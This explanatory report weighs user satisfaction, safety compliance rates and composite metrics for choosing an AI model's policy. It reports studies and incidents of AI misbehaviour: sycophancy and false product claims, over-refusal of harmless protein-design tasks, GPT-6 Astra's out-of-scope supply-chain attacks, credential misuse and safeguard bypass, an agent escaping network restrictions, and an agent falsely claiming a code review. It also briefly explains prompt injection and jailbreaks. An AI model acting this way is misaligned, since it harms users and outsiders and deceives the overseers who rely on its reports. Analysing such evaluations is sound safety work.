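*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that endorsed the user's actions or one that disapproved of them.

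After the live conversations, people who used the endorsing version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25 per cent). They were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A community that compared the two versions by ratings or intended use would have chosen the endorsing one.

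The comparison exaggerates the choice that a community would face. Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that they told one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, with no neutral version. In the live experiment nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to resist apologizing. The experiments with imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem and showed larger effects, but their participants had less at stake.

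Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary model for comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and measured its accuracy on a general-knowledge test and on one in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version each.

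| Instructions | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction relative to the first version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | **81.9%** | 0 |
| None (ordinary model) | 54.3% | 59.6% | **+0.64** |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree even at the cost of accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were least satisfied with the version that best withstood pressure, and they also found it less respectful. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, and instructing two other versions to be more so did not raise satisfaction further. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ measurably between versions, so the extra satisfaction did not indicate better help.

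Users may have disliked the first version's tone more than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, so their results cannot show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers randomly provided no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, but the information in its advice apparently outweighed the flattery. It drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot,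 and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They may also have been less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. A developer choosing between the two by user satisfaction would have chosen the better adviser.

These results are consistent if approval rises as an assistant becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls once the flattery is excessive. Ratings would then protect a community against an extreme flatterer but penalise an assistant that contradicts its users more than today's models do. The studies used different tasks and questions, so this is only a plausible reading. On this reading, P, which trains the invented community's assistant on user ratings, is more likely to produce moderate flattery that members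 barely notice than the extreme flattery that embarrassed OpenAI.

### Is it paternalism to overrule satisfied users?

A member who likes encouragement could reply that nobody else is entitled to decide she needs criticism. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users valued ChatGPT as an accessible source of therapeutic support, although about 9.5 per cent of users' discussions of it raised serious concerns, for example that it validated harmful thoughts.

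Experts who overrule users can also be wrong. Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict them. The chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, but 82.3 per cent of the researchers had expected it to push people further towards them. If those researchers had controlled the community's metric, they might have rejected an assistant that was improving members' decisions.

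User approval deserves deference only if users know what they are approving. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a problem-solving experiment in which the vast majority of participants could not tell a more sycophantic chatbot's style from a less sycophantic one's. People who think they have received an independent opinion have not chosen to be flattered. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Although this is easy to say in a survey, the result makes it hard to claim that a metric that rewards honesty imposes a foreign value on users.

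The charge of paternalism does not apply to harm that falls on others. The member's sister has an interest in the apology, and a community that considers her interest is protecting her from the member's mistake.

Members can also respect people's wish for encouragement without rewarding false agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave answers either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral one, and tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could therefore be warm to those who want warmth and still tell them when they are wrong. Members who vote for a metric that rewards this mostly bind themselves, although they also bind those who would have voted for the simpler rating.

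### Asking later and asking better questions

An immediate rating depends partly on a forecast. Let *U* be the benefit a user eventually gets from an answer. When she rates it at once, she can report only

E[*U* | what she believes after the conversation],

and the assistant has just influenced those beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, identify this as the reason why training on immediate ratings can teach a model to raise false hopes. They tested the idea with simulated customers who asked a shopping assistant about three products. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

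When Liang and colleagues trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' average score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K screen a customer wanted, although neither did. Training the assistant on ratings that customers gave after learning what they had bought raised both their scores and their satisfaction. A study with human participants also favoured the version trained on later ratings. The models were small and are now old, and most of the ratings came from another language model, but the result is good evidence for using outcome surveys where outcomes are easy to check.

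The invented community could ask members a month later whether the tax office had accepted their form. It could not check advice about a quarrel this way, because a member who never apologised may never learn what an apology would have achieved. It could instead ask for a delayed rating, in which members say whether they are still glad of the advice. The delay gives them time to hear other views, though some will forget the conversation and others will defend a decision they have already made. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction is a similar fix, but neither of the company's accounts reports how well it worked. Ralph Merkle's proposal uses a much longer interval and a much broader question, asking citizens to rate their own lives once a year.

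A later survey must sample everyone who used the assistant at the start, including people who have since stopped. Suppose 1,000 members try a new version, 200 dislike it and leave, and the remaining 800 rate it 90 on average. If the leavers would have rated it 40, the true average is 80, but an auditor who surveys only current users will report 90.

Another repair is to make people reflect before they rate. The auditor could show a member the strongest argument against the advice, or ask her directly whether the assistant had challenged her. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers some evidence that direct questions work. It asked people about uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and they rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. The chatbots were designed to differ strongly, so people might miss a subtler difference. A developer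 could also game the question by training the assistant to raise pointless objections. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may value flattery less once they can see it, but they leave this for future research. In their experiments, a simple warning that advice came from an AI system made people trust identical advice less, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

The direct question is the easiest of these repairs, and the outcome survey has the best evidence behind it. In a futarchy, a survey taken a month or even a year later need not delay the decision, because traders bet on the result in advance. Suppose the invented community bases the payout of its satisfaction shares on members' ratings three months after they received the advice, and traders expect 78 for P and 83 for R. R wins as soon as the market opens, although P would still score 90 on the day members received the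 advice. A trader who recognises flattery early can now profit by selling shares in P.

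## Safety compliance rate as the yardstick

An assistant that explains how to break into a neighbour's email account may give an accurate answer and please the member who asked. A community that wants to prevent such answers needs a rule against them and a count of how often the assistant follows it. The safety compliance rate is that count divided by the number of cases tested, and members have to define both numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of their requests are harmful, and the assistant wrongly helps with 4 per cent of those. It scores 96 per cent if the auditor tests only harmful requests, but 99.96 per cent if the auditor samples from all requests. Sampling from all requests also shrinks the lead of Q (stricter refusals) over R (better factual data) from 3.5 points to 0.035.

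OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's answer nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the cases around difficult conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, so it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, test cases and graders change. A futarchy would have to keep all three the same until its markets settle, because otherwise whoever writes the policies could raise the rate by relaxing them.

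### Safe behaviour and completed procedures

"Compliance" can also mean that a developer has carried out the procedures that a law, a contract or its own policy requires. For example, before its staff could use Astra widely, OpenAI required that copies of the model be encrypted, that every run in which it used tools be monitored, and that the model pass a set of alignment tests. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the safeguards for such a model must address both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model.

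A developer can comply perfectly in this sense while its assistant does harm. If the invented community requires 20 checks and none covers drug doses, a developer that completes all 20 scores 100 per cent even if its assistant gives a member a lethal dose. Similarly, OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy.

A procedure can also work as designed and still come too late. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions during training on 20 September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A checklist that covered only whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have recorded full compliance.

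Checking procedures is still worthwhile, because an independent auditor can find a missing safeguard before anyone gets hurt. But these checks cannot replace testing the assistant, so the invented community bases its compliance rate on the assistant's behaviour.

### Refusing everything

An assistant that refuses every request never gives a forbidden answer, so it scores 100 per cent. Many models have a milder form of this fault, called over-refusal, in which they refuse some harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for help to "kill a python process". This means stopping a computer program, but a model may refuse because the words sound violent. Training a model to reject more harmful requests can also make it reject more harmless ones.

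In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured both. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the protein: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous germ, or one that was a toxin or came from a germ under the strictest controls. They gave each version to 19 models five times. They also gave the models 15 requests with an openly harmful purpose, five times each, and seven models refused all 75 times. Five of those seven appear below.

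| Model | Openly harmful requests refused | Strictly controlled proteins refused | Harmless proteins refused | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 32.9% | 67.1 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | **78.7 points** |

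A compliance rate based on the openly harmful requests would rank all five models equally. It also would not show that refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7.

The difference in the last column is not a complete measure of safety either. The tasks with strictly controlled proteins still had a legitimate research context, so refusing them was not always right. Nearly all of the refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think a filter may have produced many of them. The figures therefore measure the service a customer gets, which may behave differently from the model alone.

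Protein design is also an unusually sensitive subject. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from existing over-refusal tests and found that the best-known tests were close to saturated. The remaining over-refusal may occur mostly in specialist work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models used for criminal law refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority, although one might expect the opposite.

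The invented community can estimate how many more legitimate questions Q would refuse than R for each violation it prevents. Suppose members ask 100,000 legitimate factual questions and make 1,000 harmful requests a month. Q would refuse 10,000 of the factual questions, while R would refuse only 2,000. But only 5 harmful requests would succeed with Q, compared with 40 with R. Choosing Q would therefore mean about 230 more refused questions for each violation prevented. That is worthwhile if a typical violation could kill someone, but not if it is a crude joke.

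Publishing the over-refusal rate next to the compliance rate would let members see this trade-off. OpenAI measures both, and reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Serious failures may be too rare for a test to find. If the assistant breaks the rule in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failure is

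(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number may be far lower, even zero. To show that failures occur less than once in a million uses, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

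Weidener and colleagues, using a slightly different formula, estimate a true refusal rate of 95.1 to 100 per cent for the models that refused all 75 openly harmful requests. Such a model could still help with almost one harmful request in 20. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the 75 trials repeated 15 prompts. If a model always responds to a given prompt the same way, the trials amount to only 15 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent.

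The limit also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. A thousand clean answers to English requests are little evidence of how safely a model will answer requests in Welsh.

Attackers can keep trying until an attempt works. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the assistant will read. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and a 19 per cent chance at the higher one. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI also publishes a stricter score that credits the model only if it withstands every attempt.

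Rare failures hardly affect market prices when shares pay in proportion to the compliance rate. Suppose the assistant would fail once in 1,000 cases under one proposal and once in 10,000 under another. Over 10 million uses, it would fail 10,000 times under the first and 1,000 times under the second. But shares that paid one cent per percentage point of compliance would be worth 99.90 and 99.99 cents. The community could instead pay 100 cents minus one cent for each failure per 10,000 cases, which would make the shares worth 90 and 99 cents. It would also need a longer test, because under the worse proposal the assistant has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 cases without a failure.

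### Crude jokes and lethal advice

Like accuracy, the compliance rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose R's 40 failures in 1,000 harmful requests consist of 38 crude jokes and two answers that could get someone killed. Q's stricter filter stops 35 of the jokes but misses the same two dangerous answers, so Q has five failures. If members count a dangerous answer as 1,000 times as bad as a joke, R's failures add up to 2,038 and Q's to 2,003, a difference of less than 2%, even though R fails eight times as often.

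Severity weights make the score depend heavily on luck. If a test of 1,000 requests produces two dangerous answers on average, about 14 per cent of tests would produce none, and about as many would produce four or more. One settlement would therefore be weak evidence of whether traders were right.

Grouping failures by severity avoids the need for exact weights. OpenAI did this when it simulated its models' behaviour on 54,218 tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags in the more serious categories for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. Astra received fewer flags in total but searched for credentials more often than Sol, so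 a community worried about stolen passwords would want that figure separately.

### One model, several rates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a very different result for Astra on 28 September 2026. It had placed the model in a simulated security test and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. These attacks were outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. As compliance rates, these results would be 70.8, 93.7 and 100 per cent.

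AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, filters designed to block such activity, so the figures do not show how often the public version would attack anyone. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

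Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. The attack would violate a strict rule, but might not violate a rule against acting without asking. AISI then reworded the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of its failures.

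In July, AISI had reported on a broader kind of rule-breaking. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal by doing something that the instructions expressly forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the results for five models, two of which appear below.

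| Share of runs or tasks with a failure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: any cheating in hacking tasks | 11.4% | 12.6% | no figure |
| AISI, September: completed supply-chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated coding tasks, assuming one flag per task | no figure | 0.13% | 0.06% |

GPT-5.5 would have a compliance rate of 88.6 per cent in the July test and 100 per cent in the September test. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation but better in OpenAI's.

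Both results for Astra could be correct, since it may behave better than Sol in ordinary programming and worse when an attack would help it finish a task. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it later added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability" across settings. A community that gives an agent access to its computers should worry more about AISI's figure. A community whose assistant only answers questions would learn little from either result.

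The auditor also has to tell the assistant what the rule is. In another AISI evaluation in 2026, agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and had live internet access for downloading tools. OpenAI says the instructions listed several systems as out of scope but did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the instructions, but AISI also identified that omission as a possible contributing cause of the agents' actions against outsiders.

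The invented community already tests its assistant with the settings members use, so the filters should be on for that test. A second test with the filters off would show how much compliance could fall if someone bypassed them.

### Safety scores that tracked general ability

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title term to mean presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to calculate an ability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

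Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. More capable models did worse on other benchmarks, with correlations of −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy and between −0.28 and −0.43 for resisting three kinds of jailbreak.

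Two measures of calibration differed widely in how strongly they correlated with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because its formula also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates calibration, had a correlation of only 0.20.

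A benchmark can be useful even if it is closely linked to ability. If members want fewer false answers, a more capable assistant that gives fewer is an improvement. But they could wrongly conclude that it is safer in every respect. In the same study, more capable models knew much more that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

Those models are long out of date, and Desai and colleagues later found disagreements between safety benchmarks that make the overall evidence less consistent. Even within the bias benchmark BBQ, Ren and colleagues had found that scores correlated closely with ability on questions that give enough information to answer (0.77), but not on ambiguous ones (−0.37).

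In Weidener and colleagues' tests, a model's developer was the strongest predictor of refusal among the factors they examined. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with a plausible range of 6 to 78. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9 per cent of the protein-design prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 7.8 per cent. Weidener and colleagues did not test whether a model's ability affected refusals, but a gap this large between two frontier models probably reflects company policy.

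Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with general ability. The invented community could do this by scoring several versions of its assistant on both accuracy and safety. If the two scores always rise together, the safety metric adds little to a decision that already considers accuracy.

### Compliance as a condition of release

A developer can make compliance a condition of release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

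Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. But it could also carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between these two faults. An agent that asked permission before every step would never exceed its authority, but it would be as unhelpful as an assistant that refuses everything.

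If a single score had added persistence to compliance, the gain in persistence might have outweighed the loss in compliance, and the model would have passed. Requiring a minimum compliance rate for release prevents this. It also removes any reward for exceeding the minimum, so a developer has less reason to train a model to refuse harmless requests. However, whoever sets the minimum can change it. The press accounts of the decision include neither a score nor a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard again.

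OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. AISI had tested an earlier version without the public model's guardrails, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this version broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the released version has stricter safeguards and that wider access requires an additional security review. AISI's test measured what the model could do when told to attack, so it did not show whether OpenAI had corrected the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

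### Counting incidents instead

A community could count actual incidents instead of failures in tests. Incidents include harms that no test designer thought of, and they show what happened and to whom. When AISI investigated the evaluation with live internet access, it found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. That is a compliance rate of 91.8 per cent, but the rate doesn't show what the agents did. Willison describes one agent that submitted a hidden attack to an outside software project and a second that pretended to have reviewed the code.

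AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. These totals do not show which model was more likely to break the rules, because each model's rate also depends on how many of the 122 runs it had. Incident counts from everyday use have the same problem, since doubling the number of members will roughly double incidents even if the assistant is no worse. Dividing by the number of uses corrects for this, but the rate leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

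Counting reported incidents can also reward people for not looking for them. Rai writes that OpenAI was reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it might find more incidents. If a futarchy's shares paid less for every incident reported, the team running the assistant could raise the shares' value by ending such a review. An outside auditor with access to the records would reduce this temptation. Even a complete count would be a poor guide to catastrophes, because the community may most need to prevent the first one.

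A compliance rate is the better metric for frequent and similar failures, such as revealing a member's address. The auditor can measure it before a release and repeat the test under the same conditions. The invented community should count rare and serious failures separately by severity class and investigate every case, because a difference of one or two could be luck.

Incidents can supply new test cases. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing how models behave, but said that how to detect failures no previous model has shown is still an open technical question.

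## Combining several measures and deciding who chooses them

The invented community wants its assistant to be accurate, satisfying and safe, and no single metric covers all three. Members can build a composite, which is a weighted sum of several metrics. They can also set a floor, a minimum value that a proposal must reach on one metric regardless of its other scores. With either method, they have to decide how much of one quality they would give up for another.

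### The same forecasts under four rules

The simplest composite is the average of the three raw scores. A common alternative first rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the proposals:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score).

The satisfaction forecasts run from 76 for Q (stricter refusals) to 90 for P (training on user ratings), so the 82 for R (better factual data) is rescaled to (82 − 76)/(90 − 76) = 6/14, or 0.43.

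| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | **88.3** | 85.5 | 88.0 | P |
| Average of rescaled scores | 0.33 | 0.39 | **0.55** | R |
| Average of raw scores, with a compliance floor of 96 | excluded | 85.5 | **88.0** | R |
| Average of raw scores, with a compliance floor of 99 | excluded | **85.5** | excluded | Q |

Rescaling changes how much each measure counts. The proposals differ by up to 14 points in satisfaction and only 4.5 in compliance, so satisfaction has more influence on the raw average. Rescaling makes 4.5 points of compliance count as much as 14 points of satisfaction or 6 of accuracy. The community would get the same ranking by keeping the raw scores and giving accuracy 36 per cent of the weight, satisfaction 16 per cent and compliance 48 per cent. Raising compliance from 95 to 99.5 would prevent nine in ten failures, but no formula can determine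 whether that is worth 14 points of satisfaction.

Small changes in the weights can also change the winner. On the raw scores, P beats R only if satisfaction has more than about 30 per cent of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two metrics. Lowering satisfaction's weight from a third to 30 per cent makes R win.

Members may agree on a range of weights even if they cannot agree on exact ones. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, accept a winner only if it wins under every weighting that the stated criteria allow. Suppose members agree that each metric should have between 25 and 50 per cent of the weight. With weights *a* for accuracy, *s* for satisfaction and *c* for compliance, R's lead over Q is

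5*a* + 6*s* − 3.5*c*.

This is at least 1 point for any weights in the agreed range, so members can rule out Q. P's lead over R is 8*s* − 6*a* − *c*, which ranges from −1.25 to 2.25 points, so members still have to choose between P and R. Using equal weights to decide would add a value judgement they have not agreed on.

An auditor who uses an AI model as a judge can add a judgement about how to weigh the criteria without anyone noticing. Pan and colleagues gave six openly available models the exact results for pairs of answers on five criteria. They told the models to declare no winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and explicitly banned majority voting. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 such conflicts, depending on the model. Whenever a model picked the same answer regardless of which was shown first, it picked the one that won on more criteria.

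Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But better reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that nobody has stated. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol ordinary text without stating any trade-offs, it failed to disclose the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8 per cent of 400 conflicts.

Rescaling across the proposals also lets a hopeless proposal change the winner. Suppose a supporter of P submits S, which would move the assistant to a cheap model. The forecasts for S are 60 for accuracy, 78 for satisfaction and 80 for compliance. S comes last, but it stretches the scales for accuracy and compliance so far that P's weaknesses there look small. P now scores 0.85 and R scores 0.75.

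The community can prevent this by fixing the minimum and maximum of each scale before anyone submits a proposal. A futarchy whose shares pay out on a composite needs fixed scales anyway, because it adopts only one proposal and the auditor never learns what the others would have scored.

### What a floor does

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) discusses the same choice for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. In these systems, accuracy often conflicts with variety, fairness or business goals. Designers can combine the metrics in a weighted sum or turn some into constraints.

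A floor suits harms that members would refuse to trade for convenience, but it can let a small difference near the minimum decide the outcome. With a floor of 96, P fails if it scores 95.9, however much users like it. If it scored 96, it would pass and beat R on the raw average. Raising the floor to 96.5 would exclude R as well and leave only Q, so a vote on the floor can decide the policy just as a direct vote would.

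The current assistant also scores 96, so a floor of 99 would rule out keeping it unchanged. Members would then have to say whether they would switch it off if no proposal passed.

A proposal can meet the floor in a forecast and still miss it in practice. Traders who expect an average of 96 for R may think compliance is about equally likely to end up above or below 96. The community could list another share that pays $1 if compliance reaches 96, and require a price of at least $0.90. R's share would trade near $0.50, so R would fail. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a proposal would need an expected compliance rate of about 97.3 to pass.

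### Arrow's theorem and benchmark rankings

Members could avoid choosing a scale by using only each metric's ranking of the proposals. Accuracy ranks them R, Q, P, satisfaction ranks them P, R, Q, and compliance ranks them Q, R, P. R beats each of the other proposals on two of the three metrics.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark with many tasks as an election in which the tasks vote and the models are candidates. Ordinal benchmarks use only the rankings on each task, while cardinal benchmarks average the scores. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

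- It turns every possible combination of rankings into one consistent ranking.
- If every metric ranks A above B, the result does too.
- No single metric always determines the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics rank those two, and not on any third option. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Many ordinal benchmarks use the mean win rate, which measures how often a model outranks its rivals. This measure violates the last condition. In the invented example, R has four wins across the three metrics, Q has three and P has two. Suppose a supporter of Q submits two inferior versions of it, which lose to Q on every metric but still beat R on compliance. Q gains six wins and R only four, so Q overtakes R by nine to eight even though neither model has changed.

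Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores on fixed scales, because an average uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. But a community that averages scores has to justify the scales. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with an unusually wide spread of scores can dominate an average. An average also rewards developers for working on tasks where progress is easier.

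"Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks" tests seven cardinal benchmarks, which combine models' scores across tasks, and eleven ordinal ones, which combine their rankings. Each test makes a change that should not affect how the original models rank overall. The ordinal tests add weaker models. The cardinal tests replace some correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on a task but keeps their order. The more the models' rankings differed from task to task, the more these changes could alter the overall ranking. In over half of the ordinal benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the list or more.

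Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes, so their results show how far a ranking can move, but it may usually move much less. Still, a community that combines accuracy, satisfaction and compliance because they measure different things should expect its ranking to be less stable than one based on three similar tests.

Comparing options two at a time and letting the majority of metrics decide meets the independence condition but can produce a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found one when they ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity on the logic questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of these metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the test's 57 subjects.

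That figure comes from a search for cycles, so it exaggerates the problem. The majority comparisons formed a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of all the small groups of models and metrics tested, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share fell to 80.84 per cent.

Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that rule out cycles. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness, which rules them out when the number of metrics is odd. Under this pattern, the options can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one option highest and the others lower the further they lie from it in either direction. The invented proposals fit this pattern in the order P, R, Q, roughly from the most accommodating assistant to the strictest, and the majority ranking is R, Q, P.

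If the rankings fit none of the patterns, Gordienko and colleagues advise checking the majority comparisons directly, since these may still give a consistent ranking or one option that beats all the others. If there is neither, they take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and choose within that group by whatever matters most for the application. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had one option that beat all the others.

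The best method also depends on what kind of manipulation the community fears. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by mean win rate, 13 by plain average, and 12 by majority comparisons. The mean win rate gives no extra credit for winning a task by a wide margin, which probably explains much of its advantage over the average.

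The method that is hardest to game by training on the test is thus one whose results people can change by submitting extra options. This is a risk in a futarchy where anyone can propose a policy. Such a futarchy would do better with averages on fixed scales or with majority comparisons, and should keep its test questions private to prevent training on them.

### Five ways to choose the formula

Someone still has to decide how much weight each measure gets. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson lists five ways to make these trade-offs, leaving aside which quantities officials should measure.

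His default is to have an elected legislature vote on changes to an explicit formula, because legislatures already make most such choices and he prefers to alter only one part of government at a time. Representatives can hear evidence and bargain, but a majority that wants Q can also raise the weight on compliance until Q wins.

A second option is the nation's market value. Citizens could sell their citizenship, and officials would add up the prices of all citizenships, land and other national assets. Nobody would have to vote on weights. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *What Is Liberal Futarchy?* that the total price of what people own is a decent measure of how well they can pursue their own ends. He also worries that a complicated metric would leave more room for corruption and gaming.

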